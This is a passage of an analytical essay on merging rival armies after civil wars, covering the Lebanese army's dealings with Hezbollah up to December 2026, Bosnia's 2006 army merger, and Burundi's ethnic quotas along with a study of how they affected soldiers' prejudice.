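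1. The area between the Israeli border and the Litani River.
2. The area from the Litani north to the Awali River.
3. Beirut and its surroundings.
4. The Beqaa Valley in the east.
5. The rest of the country.

The plan had no clear timetable. The army announced in January 2026 that it had finished the first stage, in which it destroyed so many weapons that it ran out of explosives. Hezbollah did not resist, but it had apparently moved much of its heavy weaponry north of the Litani, and it warned that seizures elsewhere could start a civil war. Hezbollah's leaders refused to accept the second stage, which was due to begin in mid-February.

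A new war then overtook the plan. Iran's supreme leader died in an attack on 28 February, and Hezbollah fired on Israel in retaliation on 2 March. The Lebanese cabinet banned Hezbollah's military activities the same day. Israel responded with heavy strikes and later a ground invasion. By the ceasefire on 16 April, Israeli attacks had killed more than 2,100 people and over 1.2 million had fled their homes, according to Lebanese figures reported in *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street* (Cruise, 2026).

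On 26 June Lebanon and Israel signed a framework agreement, sponsored by the United States, under which Lebanon must disarm every armed group and Israel will withdraw as this happens. The army was to start in two pilot zones. Reuters' *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli withdrawal, official says* (2026) describes troops entering Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh on 21 July. Israeli forces fired on the soldiers, saying the troops had crossed into Israel's security zone. By November Firas al-Shoufi was calling the pilot zones a failure in *The Army Confronts the Campaigns* (2026), a column in the pro-Hezbollah newspaper Al-Akhbar. The newspaper has an interest in that verdict, but there is little sign that the army has got far beyond the pilot zones.

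The dispute has since led to a court case and street protests. In October the authorities stopped a truck carrying about half a tonne of explosives. Hezbollah admitted the explosives were its own and said they were for use against Israeli forces. Naharnet's *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council* (2026) reports that on 1 December the cabinet sent the case to the Judicial Council, a security court whose verdicts are final, and Hezbollah's two ministers walked out. Hezbollah's supporters blocked roads for four days. A car struck and killed a soldier, and the security agencies detained 17 people accused of throwing hand grenades, according to Houssari's *Hezbollah warns of ‘surprises’ as clashes with Lebanese army continue* (2026). The prime minister, Nawaf Salam, has refused to lift the March ban, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters’ Insult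 to Taif Agreement ‘High Treason’* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Hezbollah has lost most of its legal cover and many of its weapons in the south. It keeps an arsenal elsewhere and rejects both the ban and the June agreement.

### Would the army split?

Haykal prefers to negotiate with Hezbollah because he fears that Shia soldiers would refuse to fight it, as they refused to fight Amal in 1984. A senior officer told the Arab Reform Initiative that Shia officers see disarmament as completely illegitimate because of Israel's attacks since March. That month Al-Akhbar published a statement by anonymous "Patriotic Officers" who opposed any confrontation, though it is unclear whether serving officers wrote it. Jacques Neriah, a former Israeli intelligence official, also says in i24NEWS's *Lebanese army could fracture if ordered to confront Hezbollah* (2026) that the risk of a sectarian split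 helps explain why Salam has held back.

The army is in poor shape for such a fight in any case. It has just under 80,000 members, whose pay is worth about 30 percent of what it was before the 2019 economic crisis. Many have second jobs, and thousands have left. Hezbollah may have about 40,000 fighters.

Damj has changed what a split would look like. The Arab Reform Initiative thinks the damage would probably be more limited than in the civil war, because no brigade belongs to one community any more. That seems right about whole brigades walking out, but soldiers in every unit could now refuse orders at once, and Haykal has no all-Christian or all-Sunni brigade to send instead. Lebanon's government also can't easily raise a brigade of loyalists, as Mugabe did in Zimbabwe. These limits protect Shia civilians from an army controlled by their rivals, but they also protect Hezbollah.

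Haykal's critics say his caution has turned into inaction. Naharnet's *Defense Minister condemns attacks on army after Geagea's criticism* (2026) reports that Geagea, who again leads the Lebanese Forces, said in November that "the army commander is on the other side of our political vision". Haykal answered that anyone opposed to the army's national mission was on the other side. The critics' best point is that Hezbollah was at its weakest just after the 2024 war, and a plan without deadlines gave it more than a year to move weapons and recover its confidence.

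Some of them also accuse Haykal of wanting to be president. The suspicion is natural, since Joseph Aoun and two earlier commanders, Fouad Chehab and Michel Suleiman, all became president after keeping the army out of internal quarrels. The Arab Reform Initiative finds it more plausible that Haykal, who joined the army in 1990 and trained while it was being rebuilt, fears it will split again.

Soldiers deserted in 1983 and 1984 after the army went into action, but the army also broke apart in 1976, after politicians had kept it on the sidelines and its officers had grown frustrated. This record does not clearly show that holding the army back keeps it together. In both periods, many soldiers were serving a government whose policy their own community's leaders rejected.

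For this reason Berri may matter more than Haykal. In 1984 he called on Shia soldiers to leave the army. But in October 2026 he said that "the army is a red line", according to Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026). In December he kept his ministers in the government and his supporters off the streets. His support has limits, since Amal also rejects the June agreement and Berri reportedly advised against sending the explosives case to the Judicial Council. Even so, Shia soldiers are less likely to desert while the country's most powerful Shia politician is telling people to leave the army alone.

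The army has also shown that it can do more than its warnings suggest. It has destroyed Hezbollah's weapons in the south and faced the group's supporters in the streets, and no unit is known to have broken away. This record suggests that it could keep stopping trucks, guarding roads and seizing the arms it finds instead of waiting for Hezbollah's consent. The army has not shown that it could storm Hezbollah's strongholds in the Beqaa or in Beirut's southern suburbs.

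### What could persuade Hezbollah to disarm

Even a braver army would face a commitment problem, because Israel holds about 6 percent of Lebanon and will leave only as Hezbollah disarms, while Hezbollah says it will not disarm under occupation. Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, has described giving up the weapons as annihilation. He has an interest in saying so, but many Shia civilians have reason to worry about what would protect them if Hezbollah disarmed.

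Merging Hezbollah into the army, the standard solution, looks difficult. If the army took in all 40,000 fighters, a third of its soldiers would come from one party and one community, and other Lebanese would see this as handing the army to Hezbollah. If it took 3,000, as in the 1990s, Hezbollah would get almost no protection in return for giving up its arsenal. Picard also doubted that Hezbollah's guerrilla training prepared men for a regular army.

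An outside guarantor could make a smaller merger safer, but Lebanon is about to have fewer foreign troops because the United Nations force in the south is leaving. In August Lebanon and Israel agreed on a shortlist of countries that might send troops to verify the disarmament, and the United States was to choose among them (Gebeily, 2026, *Lebanon, Israel agree shortlist of countries that could send troops*). In November Ghada Halawi reported in *The Attack on the Army Commander* (2026), a column for the news site Al-Modon, that there was still no agreement on the force.

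## Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the armies merged ten years after the war

Bosnia and Herzegovina merged its armies in 2006, ten years after they had stopped fighting. By then nearly all the wartime soldiers had gone home, and foreign troops had been in the country since the war ended. Unlike Lebanon, which had broken up its sectarian brigades and mixed the men, Bosnia kept infantry battalions that each descend from one wartime army and put them under joint commands.

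The war began in April 1992, when Bosnia tried to leave Yugoslavia, and three armies fought in it. The Army of the Republic was mostly Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim). The Croatian Defence Council (HVO) began as the armed wing of a Croat nationalist party, the HDZ. The Bosnian Serb army, under General Ratko Mladić, took over weapons, bases and officers from the Yugoslav army. Bosniaks and Croats also fought each other until March 1994, when they agreed to form a Federation.

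### Why Dayton left rival armies in place

The Dayton Peace Agreement of December 1995 kept Bosnia as one country but divided it into two "entities" with wide powers, the Bosniak-Croat Federation and the Serb-run Republika Srpska. Richard Holbrooke, the American diplomat who did the most to negotiate the agreement, later wrote that its most serious flaw was leaving two opposing armies in one country.

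Short writes in *The Orao Affair* that nobody had planned this. According to Holbrooke, a single army was impossible because NATO, whose troops would enforce the ceasefire, refused to disarm anyone. The recent American experience in Somalia had made NATO wary of open-ended missions. The constitution gave the entities every power it did not expressly assign to the state, so control of the armies went to them by default. The only link between the armies was a Standing Committee on Military Matters, which had no power and did not meet until 1998.

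The Dayton agreement forbade each army to enter the other entity without permission. But both sides kept the means to defend themselves, so neither had to rely on the other's promises. The Bosnian Serbs highly valued keeping their own army. In 1996 its journal called it "the only guarantee to the Serb people" of a peaceful life.

### The Federation's merger on paper

The Federation's two armies were supposed to have merged already. The 1994 agreement provided for a unified command, which the parties formally completed in December 1997. But in 2001 the Federation army's 24,000 soldiers were still divided into three Bosniak corps and one Croat corps, and the two groups served together only at headquarters.

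Below that level they remained two armies. Each kept the property and equipment it had seized in the war, ran its own supply system and had its own bank account. The joint account stayed almost empty. In the late 1990s the Croat part got all its money from abroad, 83 percent of it from Croatia, while the Bosniak part got about 40 percent from the Gulf. Some observers argued that the Croat units were a foreign force, which the Dayton agreement prohibited.

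The arrangement nearly collapsed in 2001. The HDZ lost ground to a ten-party coalition in the November 2000 elections and responded by walking out of the Federation's institutions and trying to set up Croat self-rule. It asked Croat soldiers to refuse orders from non-Croats. Many tore the Federation badge off their uniforms, and Croat officers met the HVO's wartime leaders to discuss forming a new army. Officers who left their posts received money from the Hercegovačka Bank, which financed much of the self-rule campaign.

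The Croat officers could plan to leave as an army because their forces had remained a separate army, but they also needed someone to pay them. International investigators targeted the bank, and Croatia's foreign ministry declared its support for Bosnia's institutions. The Federation army survived under a new defence minister, although its highest-ranking Croat, General Dragan Ćurčić, resigned, saying he wanted to stay loyal to the Croat people.

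### Arming one side to deter attack

The United States meanwhile tried to make the Federation too strong to attack, as an alternative to merging the armies. At Dayton, the Bosnian delegation had wanted American military help as a condition of signing. Britain and France feared that arming the Bosniaks would restart the war, so American officials promised the help verbally and left it out of the treaty.

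The programme, called Train and Equip, began in May 1996. An American company, Military Professional Resources Incorporated, did the training. It had helped reshape Croatia's army before an offensive that destroyed Croatia's breakaway Serb state in a week. The Federation received tanks, hundreds of artillery pieces and a squadron of helicopters. James Pardew, the American ambassador in charge, said that "if somebody wants a fight it will be more than fair". By January 1998 the Federation had also sent 1,500 people abroad for training, most to Turkey.

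| | Federation army | Bosnian Serb army |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in 1998 | Over 400 million Deutschmarks | 70 million Deutschmarks |
| Soldiers in 2001 | 24,000 | 10,000 |
| Soldiers after the cuts of 2002–03 | 14,000 | 6,500 |
| Main tank | American M60 | Soviet-designed T-55, which the M60's makers built it to destroy |
| Main foreign backers | United States, Turkey, Gulf states, Croatia | Yugoslavia, which paid the officers until 2002 |

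Deterrence of this kind avoids the hardest part of a merger, because the Federation never had to hand its defence to an army it shared with the Serbs. But it steadily shifted the balance of power against the Bosnian Serbs, who could see that they would be weaker every year. In Fearon's model, such a shift makes fighting early attractive. Pardew justified the programme by saying that the war had had an aggressor and a victim. That described 1992 better than 1996, because the Serb army was close to defeat by the end of the war.

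Nobody attacked, but NATO troops were also there, which is enough to explain it. Train and Equip probably made a later merger harder. In 1998 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of governments and organisations that oversaw the settlement, complained that the two entities' armies were diverging in doctrine and training. The Federation also could not afford the army it had built. Auditors who examined the budgets for 2000 warned that by 2002 it would be able to pay only one soldier in three, while Republika Srpska would be able to pay two in three.

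### The Orao affair

By 2001 Bosnia was spending about 6 percent of its national income on defence, four times the European average. That July its presidency, which has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member, asked to join the Partnership for Peace, a NATO programme for non-members that can lead to membership. NATO replied that Bosnia would need a state-level defence ministry and chain of command, but it did not ask for a single army.

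Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader, told Short that the idea of merging the armies "started with me". In May 2002 he became High Representative, the foreign official who supervised the peace settlement and could impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. That same month the Serb member of the presidency vetoed a much milder reform.

Ashdown's opportunity came from a case involving the Orao Aviation Institute, an aircraft repair company in Republika Srpska. On 9 September 2002 the American embassy said it had information suggesting that a Bosnian business, meaning Orao, was breaking the United Nations embargo on Iraq. Republika Srpska's defence ministry cleared Orao the next day, and Orao promised to file charges against its accusers.

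In October NATO troops searched the factory, staying all weekend because nobody could produce the keys to some of the safes. They found that Orao had been supplying parts and technical help for Iraq's MiG fighters. One letter about further shipments was dated 25 September, two weeks after the embassy's warning. Someone had also asked the Iraqis to remove Orao's name from the equipment and hide the manuals written in Serbian.

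All of Bosnia now faced possible sanctions over Republika Srpska's actions. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told Republika Srpska's prime minister that its investigation was a mockery. The entity's defence minister and its army's chief of staff resigned. Mirko Šarović, by then the Serb member of the state presidency, resigned in April 2003. He had chaired Republika Srpska's Supreme Defence Council when the deal went through. Ashdown had been preparing to remove him, although the Bosniak member of the presidency had warned that this might destabilise the country. Ashdown then abolished the council and deleted the words "sovereignty" and "independence" from Republika Srpska's constitution.

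Short argues that the merger would not have happened without Orao. The scandal removed several people who could have blocked reform, and it made the case for state control hard to argue against. But other pressures were growing anyway. Neither entity could pay its soldiers, and Slobodan Milošević's fall in Serbia had left the Bosnian Serbs without their old patron. The reform that directly followed Orao also kept both armies, so the scandal better explains when that first step came than why the armies later merged.

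### Two commissions and the pull of NATO

In May 2003 Ashdown set up a Defence Reform Commission, in which officials from the state and both entities sat with representatives of NATO and other international organisations. Its chairman, Locher, and one of its advisers, Donley, report that it agreed unanimously on 293 pages of proposals that September. Bosnia got a state defence ministry, a Joint Staff and an Operational Command, but the entities' ministries continued to recruit, train, equip and pay the soldiers.

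This division of labour worked badly. In 2004 Bosnia had three defence ministries and two armies. One group of officials needed months of formal meetings to agree to exchange staff telephone directories. NATO kept Bosnia out of the Partnership for Peace because the country was not handing over war crimes suspects.

The worst of these failures concerned Mladić, who was still in hiding. There was evidence that members of the Bosnian Serb army had been helping him and other fugitives. In December 2004 Ashdown gave the commission a new mandate to move the entities' remaining defence powers to the state, but even this did not require the two armies to give up their separate combat forces.

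Raffi Gregorian, the NATO official who co-chaired the second commission, told Short that Republika Srpska's leaders themselves asked to go further. They lost so much support at home with each round of reform, he said, that they preferred a single round thorough enough for NATO membership. Gregorian had an interest in presenting the merger as the Serbs' choice, and they made that choice under heavy pressure. Still, his account makes political sense. NATO had by then made clear that it would not admit a country with two armies and three defence ministries, so stopping halfway would have meant another painful round later. Some politicians in Republika Srpska would have preferred Bosnia to have no army at all.

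The commission reported in September 2005, and a new defence law put its main proposals into effect. On 1 January 2006 the entities lost their defence ministries, commands and military budgets. The law also ended conscription and abolished a reserve of 60,000, whose six divisions existed only on paper. Bosnia joined the Partnership for Peace in December 2006.

### One battalion from each army

The Defence Reform Commission's *AFBIH* (2005) describes a force of 9,000 to 10,000 professionals. Its core is nine infantry battalions, three descended from each wartime army. Three brigades, with headquarters in Banja Luka, Tuzla and Mostar, each command one battalion from each army. This is bloc integration at a low level, because the former enemies serve in separate battalions but answer to the same brigade commander.

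The three battalions from each wartime army also form a regiment, which looks after their traditions. Each regiment's headquarters has fewer than ten people, who run a museum and organise ceremonies but cannot give military orders. Soldiers wear their regiment's badge on the left arm and the Bosnian flag on the right.

The plan did not reserve any battalion for one ethnic group. Recruits choose their regiment, and if it is full they can take a place elsewhere, wait or leave. The commission expected them to choose mainly by friendship and closeness to home. Because the war had largely sorted the country by ethnicity, this was likely to keep battalions mostly Bosniak, Croat or Serb. Artillery, engineers, signals and other specialists have one regiment per branch for the whole country, and the presidency must ensure that all three peoples have a minimum share of each.

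Orders pass from the presidency to the defence minister, then to the chief of the Joint Staff. Below him are an Operational Command, which controls the brigades, and a Support Command, which handles personnel, supplies and training. The minister, the chief of staff and the two commanders each have two deputies, and each leader and his deputies must all come from different groups. Under the 2003 rules, the minister's ethnicity also affected which generals could hold the top commands, so a change of government could force a reshuffle, until the 2005 reform ended that link.

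Each group's strongest protection is probably the rule that the presidency must act by consensus. Any one member can stop the army from being used, so two of the peoples cannot lawfully send it against the third. In Zimbabwe, ZIPRA had a share of the battalions but no veto over how Mugabe used the army. The consensus rule may also leave Bosnia's army unable to act in a crisis that threatens the state, because the Serb member could veto its use against a Serb secession.

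Separate battalions could also leave the army more easily than mixed ones. The commission planned to station the Serb regiment's battalions permanently in Republika Srpska, and battalions normally keep their rifles, machine guns, mortars and anti-tank weapons in their own garrisons. But the heavier support belongs to mixed units, and the state pays everyone. Rebel battalions would be light infantry with no supply system, so they would start out much weaker than the Croat corps did in 2001.

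### The army in 2026

The merged army has held together for almost 21 years but is understaffed. In June, Sladojević (2026) reported in *Alarm u Oružanim snagama BiH* that only 80 percent of its posts were filled, which the soldiers' union blamed on low pay.

The defence minister, Zukan Helez, is more positive. At the army's anniversary on 1 December, he said that its budget had risen by half, to 450 million marks, and that pay had gone up four times during his term. NATO evaluators had recently given three of its units their top mark. Federalna's *Oružane snage BiH obilježile 21. godišnjicu* (2026) also quotes a member of the presidency as saying the army had taken in nearly 4,000 people in four years. With a fifth of the posts still empty, many others must have left. The ministry still wants more money, and has asked for 715.6 million marks for 2027, 258 million more than its provisional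 limit, according to Oslobođenje's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH traži 715 miliona KM za narednu godinu* (2026).

The war still divides the soldiers as well. On 9 September Helez announced that he had signed complaints against 37 members of the armed forces for glorifying Mladić, whom a United Nations tribunal had convicted of genocide. Federalna's *Helez prijavio 37 pripadnika Oružanih snaga BiH zbog veličanja Ratka Mladića* (2026) reports that ten cases went to state prosecutors and that the ministry's inspectors kept the other 27 for further investigation. Two weeks later Helez ended the contracts of two soldiers. Krešić's *Ministar obrane BiH otpustio dvojicu vojnika zbog veličanja Mladića* (2026) reports that Republika Srpska's prime minister, Savo Minić, called this persecution of Serbs in the armed forces.

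If the army is near its planned size, the 37 people are only about 0.4 percent of it, though others may share their views and keep quiet. Two of the 37 were new recruits still in training, so the problem is not limited to ageing veterans. The Serb regiment officially celebrates 12 May, the Bosnian Serb army's old holiday, as its regimental day. The army therefore asks its Serb soldiers to honour the force that Mladić commanded but punishes them for honouring Mladić himself. That distinction is defensible, since most of his soldiers were not convicted of anything, but it will always be hard to enforce.

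Politicians threaten the merger more than soldiers do. Milorad Dodik, whose party governs Republika Srpska, celebrated its victory in the October 2026 elections by demanding the return of the entity's army, along with its own border police and intelligence service. He said Serb deputies had voted these powers away under pressure, according to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet. Kozar (2026), in *Dodik bi opet vojsku*, answers that the state holds these powers legitimately, with the support of Serb deputies. Both have a point, given how freely Ashdown dismissed people at the time.

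Dodik has made the threat before. Faktor's *Šta Dodik hoće od Oružanih snaga BiH i može li to ostvariti* reports that, as a member of the state presidency, he announced that Republika Srpska would withdraw its consent to the joint army and form its own, but Republika Srpska did not get its own army then. He may also hope for outside protection. Sarajevo Times' *Dodik after Serbia’s Military Exercise* (2026) reports that, after watching a Serbian military exercise in September, he said people in Republika Srpska regarded Serbia's army as their own.

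### Did NATO secure the peace first?

The merger cannot explain Bosnia's first ten years of peace, because the rival armies still existed. NATO troops are a much better explanation. The Defence Reform Commission credited international forces with providing the security that Bosnia needed to recover, and wrote that improved security had made it possible to discuss state control of the armies.

This order of events also dealt with Walter's main objection to mergers, that the weaker side loses its own defences before the new army can protect it. In Bosnia the outside guarantor arrived ten years before the merger and stayed through it, though European Union troops took over from NATO at the end of 2004. The merger was also small. The armies together had about 430,000 soldiers at the end of the war, and the 2003 reform cut the active force to 12,000, less than 3 percent of that. Nearly everyone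 who might have competed for a place in the new army had left years earlier.

All this fits Krebs and Licklider's suspicion that the conditions that allow a deep merger are the ones that already allow peace. But besides ten years of security, Bosnia's merger took two scandals, the offer of NATO membership and a foreign official who could dismiss people who obstructed him. Few countries coming out of a civil war will have all of these, so Bosnia is a poor model for a peace agreement that needs the merger to work in its first year.

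The merger has probably made a new war harder to start. In 2002 Republika Srpska had an army with its own general staff and officers paid by Belgrade. Dodik would now have to build one, or persuade three battalions to give up their state salaries and follow him. That may be partly why he has not taken the army back, though he has threatened to more than once.

While foreign troops remain in Bosnia, no one can say how much of the restraint comes from the merger. In 2005 the commission expected the new army to let Bosnia manage without foreign troops. The European force is still there twenty-one years later, although reserve troops that had joined it for an exercise began to leave in September 2026, according to BN's *Rezervne trupe EUFOR-a počinju povlačenje iz BiH* (2026).

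## Burundi, where quotas balanced the army

Burundi barred any one ethnic group from filling more than half of its army. About 85 percent of Burundians are Hutu, 14 percent are Tutsi, and most of the rest are Twa, so the Tutsi could hold as many places as the Hutu. Burundi also had former enemies serve alongside each other, unlike Bosnia, which kept separate battalions.

### An army that could overturn an election

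Tutsis dominated Burundi's government and army for most of the three decades after independence in 1962. In 1993 voters elected the first Hutu president, Melchior Ndadaye. Tutsi officers killed him that October in an attempted coup, and a civil war began between the army, whose commanders were mostly Tutsi, and several Hutu rebel movements.

Hutu politicians had learned that winning an election was not enough while Tutsis controlled the army. Above all, they wanted to rebalance the security forces, according to *Mission Accomplished?*, a policy brief by Vandeginste and Raffoul (2023). Tutsi politicians feared what an elected majority might do to them, partly because of the 1994 genocide of Tutsis in neighbouring Rwanda. Each side had a commitment problem, since neither could trust the other with full control of the security forces.

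In a talk outlined in the University of Notre Dame's *Barriers to Peace* (2012), the researcher Kristen Harkness argued that rebels will not trust a settlement that keeps them out of the army, but that letting them in may provoke extremists in the army to revolt. Officers who expect to lose power have a reason to strike first, as in South Africa's old army. A quota reduces that loss by promising Tutsis up to half the army, however many Hutus want to join.

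### The 50 percent ceiling

The peace agreement signed in Arusha, Tanzania, on 28 August 2000 barred any one ethnic group from making up more than half of the army for a period that the Senate would determine. The stated aims were to prevent genocide and coups. Having both groups in the army would make it harder to use it to massacre Tutsis or remove a Hutu president. The 2005 constitution replaced the ceiling with parity, which ConstitutionNet's *The review of constitutionalized ethnic quotas in Burundi* gives as 50 percent Hutu and 50 percent Tutsi in both the army and the police. Relative to their share of the population, Tutsis therefore get about six times as many places as Hutus.

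Under the Arusha agreement, recruits would join as individuals, and commanders would get their posts on merit, subject to ethnic balance. Merit and ethnic balance were likely to conflict, because Burundi had long kept most Hutus out of higher education. The agreement therefore called for accelerated officer training for former rebels, in Burundi and abroad. It left the army's size to the transitional government and many details of the merger to a committee of soldiers, rebels and foreign advisers.

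The ceiling was based on ethnicity, regardless of which side a person had fought on, so a Hutu with no combat experience counted the same as a Hutu rebel veteran. The main Hutu rebel movement, the CNDD-FDD, had not taken part in the Arusha talks and later negotiated a share for its own members. Under a 2003 deal, the old army would supply 60 percent of the officers and the CNDD-FDD 40 percent. If all the rebel officers were Hutu, one in six of the old army's officers also had to be Hutu for the officer corps to be half Tutsi. That may have been hard to achieve because Tutsis had dominated the old officer corps for so long.

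The new National Defence Force was formed at the end of 2004. In 2005 the CNDD-FDD won the elections and its leader, Pierre Nkurunziza, became president. As in Zimbabwe, a former rebel movement now governed, but the constitution limited how far it could remake the army. In October 2004 Nkurunziza had said that his party opposed quotas and that the constitution would have to change on this point.

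Demobilisation went on alongside the merger. The Arusha agreement listed who could be demobilised, including volunteers, disabled soldiers, those outside the age limits and those with too little schooling to train. Soldiers leaving the old army received a pension and, for two years, an allowance meant to keep them at about the living standard of those who stayed. They and the former rebels could also get training and start-up materials for a civilian trade.

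Gilligan, Mvukiyehe and Samii (2012), in *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life*, used a bureaucratic failure in the programme to estimate the effect of this help. They found that it cut poverty among former fighters by 20 to 35 percentage points. Since many veterans had other support, their good behaviour cannot all be credited to the merged army.

### A natural experiment with the retirement age

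Social psychologists have found that contact between groups can reduce prejudice, but many political scientists expected ethnic quotas to increase it and harden ethnic identities. Samii (2013), in *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration*, tested both ideas on soldiers from Burundi's old army.

A soldier who hated Hutus was probably more likely to leave the merged army, so comparing those who stayed with those who left would not isolate the effect of staying. Samii used the retirement age instead. From late 2005, as the merger was starting, the army regularly retired soldiers who had reached 45. A man of 44 could stay and serve with former rebels, while a man of 46 usually went home. There is little reason to think that the two had different attitudes beforehand, so a sudden difference in attitudes at the age limit is probably an effect of staying in.

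The comparison would fail if soldiers had lied about their age to keep their jobs. In that case the sample should contain suspiciously many men just below the limit, and Samii found no sign of this. The army also applied the rule imperfectly, so the age limit changed a man's chance of serving without fully deciding it. Samii corrected for this, roughly as follows:

effect of serving = change in attitudes at the age limit ÷ change in the share serving at the age limit

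If the share still serving fell by 80 percentage points at the limit, for example, the change in attitudes would be divided by 0.8.

In the summer of 2007 Samii's team interviewed 1,086 members of the old army, 902 of them Tutsi and 184 Hutu. The team picked demobilised soldiers at random from official lists in 66 of the country's 129 communes, and serving members from barracks and police stations in the same communes. About 90 percent of the people first chosen took part. Those still serving had spent about 18 months in the merged force by then.

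People seldom admit to prejudice, so Samii looked for it in how they behaved during the interview. The team assigned its 17 Tutsi and 7 Hutu interviewers to respondents at random. Samii then counted how often each respondent dodged 23 sensitive questions, such as which party he supported or whether he had seen civilians being killed, and added the interviewer's impression of how willing he was to talk. Samii measured prejudice as the extra reluctance that respondents showed towards interviewers from the other group, because an unprejudiced person should be about as open with a Hutu interviewer as with a Tutsi one.

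Ethnic salience is how much people's ethnicity matters to them. Samii measured it by asking respondents directly whether they supported their own ethnic group's ideas, whether their well-being depended on the group's, and whether they cared what happened to its members.

### What the soldiers' answers showed

Samii's model, using the 161 men within five years of the age limit, implies that retired men dodged 12 percent of sensitive questions with an interviewer from their own group and 22 percent with one from the other group. For men who had stayed in the army, the figures were 13 and 14 percent, so serving in the merged army had closed nearly all of the gap.

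The estimated nine-percentage-point reduction in the gap is uncertain. Its standard error is five points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 19 points to an increase of about one. Samii also repeated the analysis in other ways and with narrower and wider age ranges. In the table, standard errors are in brackets, and a value of 1 is about one standard deviation in every row except the first.

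| Effect of serving in the merged army | Within 4 years of the limit | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice: share of items dodged | −0.04 (0.10) | −0.09 (0.05) | −0.08 (0.03) |
| Prejudice: index, adjusted for differences between interviewers | −0.96 (0.52) | −0.89 (0.53) | −0.77 (0.30) |
| Prejudice: index, giving more weight to men nearest the limit | −0.94 (0.89) | −0.99 (0.61) | – |
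| Prejudice: index, adjusted for income and economic outlook | −0.66 (0.46) | −0.70 (0.38) | −0.36 (0.35) |
| Ethnic salience | −0.33 (0.74) | −0.03 (0.56) | −0.09 (0.33) |

All eleven estimates for prejudice are negative, but they are not independent because they reuse many of the same men. Only two are more than twice their standard error. Both come from the widest age range, 36 to 55, and men that far apart in age are less alike than men of 44 and 46. Mixed service probably reduced prejudice, but the size of the effect is unknown.

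The evidence on salience is weaker. Samii found no sign that quotas made soldiers think more about ethnicity and calls the effect benign, but the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. Even the most precise estimate in the table is compatible with an increase of half a standard deviation.

It is also unclear what about the army changed these men. Those who stayed served with Hutus, but they also kept their military training and discipline, and Samii acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two effects. Resentment among the retired men could also explain part of the gap. Incomes did not clearly fall at the age limit, but 56 of 61 retired men just above it thought they were worse off than colleagues who had stayed. A Tutsi veteran who won't tell a Hutu stranger about the war may also be afraid rather than prejudiced, though less fear would help an army about as much as less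 dislike.

The men near the age limit were unusual. About 93 percent were Tutsi, nearly all were sergeants or other non-commissioned officers, and they had served for 24 years on average. If 18 months in a mixed army could soften their attitudes, it might well do the same for younger soldiers. But the study did not test the effect of serving in a mixed army on former rebels, and the barracks sample left out commissioned officers, who were best placed to organise a coup.

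### Why tolerant soldiers do not explain the peace

Even a precise estimate would not show that the merger kept the peace. The retired men were apparently more guarded towards the other group, but they did not go back to war either. Samii compared soldiers who all lived under the same settlement, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it.

Attitudes in the ranks may also matter less than decisions at the top. A small group of officers killed Ndadaye in 1993, and political leaders ended the war that followed. By 2007 the CNDD-FDD was in power and had no reason to rebel, regardless of what Tutsi sergeants thought of Hutus.

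The behaviour of the army as a whole is better evidence. Samii judged in 2013 that the quotas had produced a cohesive institution. A political crisis tested that judgement in 2015.

### The coup attempt of 2015

Nkurunziza's decision to seek a third term in 2015 split the ruling party and led to mass demonstrations, which the authorities violently repressed. On 13 May, while Nkurunziza was abroad, General Godefroid Niyombare announced on the radio that he had removed the president. Niyombare was a Hutu and a former rebel who had led the army and the intelligence service. Some officers from the old army joined him. The chief of staff, Prime Niyongabo, also a former rebel, stayed loyal to the president. The coup collapsed within two days.

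The ceiling did not prevent a coup attempt, but the attempt was very different from the one in 1993. Former rebels led both sides, and the army did not divide into Hutu and Tutsi camps. Vandeginste and Raffoul report that some ruling-party leaders returned to ethnic language during the crisis and some Tutsis warned of a coming genocide, but neither seems to have persuaded most Burundians. Vandeginste and Raffoul credit the quotas with helping to make ethnicity less important in politics. The mixed army probably contributed, but so did the rule that parties must put up candidates from more than one group.

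Human rights organisations reported that the security forces afterwards arrested, abducted or killed many soldiers from the old army, most of them Tutsi. Others fled. Some soldiers did join armed groups against the government, so its fear of disloyalty had some basis, but that cannot justify abductions and killings.

An ethnic quota gives little protection against a purge of this kind. If the army replaces a Tutsi colonel from the old army with a Tutsi who owes his career to the ruling party, the ethnic ratio stays the same. Many Tutsi members of parliament already depend on the party in a similar way. After the 2020 elections, 39 of the CNDD-FDD's 86 members of the National Assembly were Tutsi, but any member who disobeys the party can lose their seat.

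### What is left of the quotas in 2026

The ruling party has found ways to hold power outside the bodies that the quotas cover. Vandeginste and Raffoul describe an informal "club of the generals", all Hutu former combatants, that leads the party. The party's youth league, the Imbonerakure, has no ethnic quota, and part of it has become a feared militia. A new constitution in 2018 kept most of the ethnic quotas but abolished the one for the intelligence service, which the government's opponents greatly fear. Mugabe used 5 Brigade in much the same way, although nothing in Burundi since 2005 compares with the killing in Matabeleland.

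Militias are still a problem. *COI Focus Burundi. Situation sécuritaire* (2025) cites sources who describe collusion between the security services and the Imbonerakure youth league. According to the United Nations special rapporteur on Burundi, the league's members are free to commit abuses. In 2025 the army also fought armed groups of Rwandan-language speakers around the Kibira forest in the north-west, and some of the clashes were very deadly.

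The 2018 constitution gave the Senate five years to decide whether to keep the quotas in the executive, the legislature and the judiciary. The Senate opened its review on 31 July 2023. When senators consulted ministry officials that October, most of those present opposed abolishing the quotas, according to Le Renouveau, a Burundian newspaper. Another Le Renouveau report gives a practical objection, that abolishing them would mean revising the constitution so close to the 2025 and 2027 elections.

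The quotas still shaped the Senate chosen for 2025 to 2030. Le Renouveau reports that it has equal numbers of elected Hutus and Tutsis, plus three Twa members whom the electoral commission appointed. The CNDD-FDD won all ten elected seats. The army's ceiling also appears to remain in force, but it is much harder to tell whether the army still meets it. The Senate can investigate whether it does and, under the Arusha formula, decides how long the ceiling lasts, so the ruling party now controls both decisions.

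It has little reason to abolish a ceiling that no longer stops it from running the army. The army last split over who should be president, so the next serious strain may come with the presidential election, which Iwacu's *Le mandat du Rapporteur spécial sur les droits de l'homme au Burundi* (2026) dates to 3 May 2027.

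## Sudan, Congo and Syria, where the merger itself was fought over

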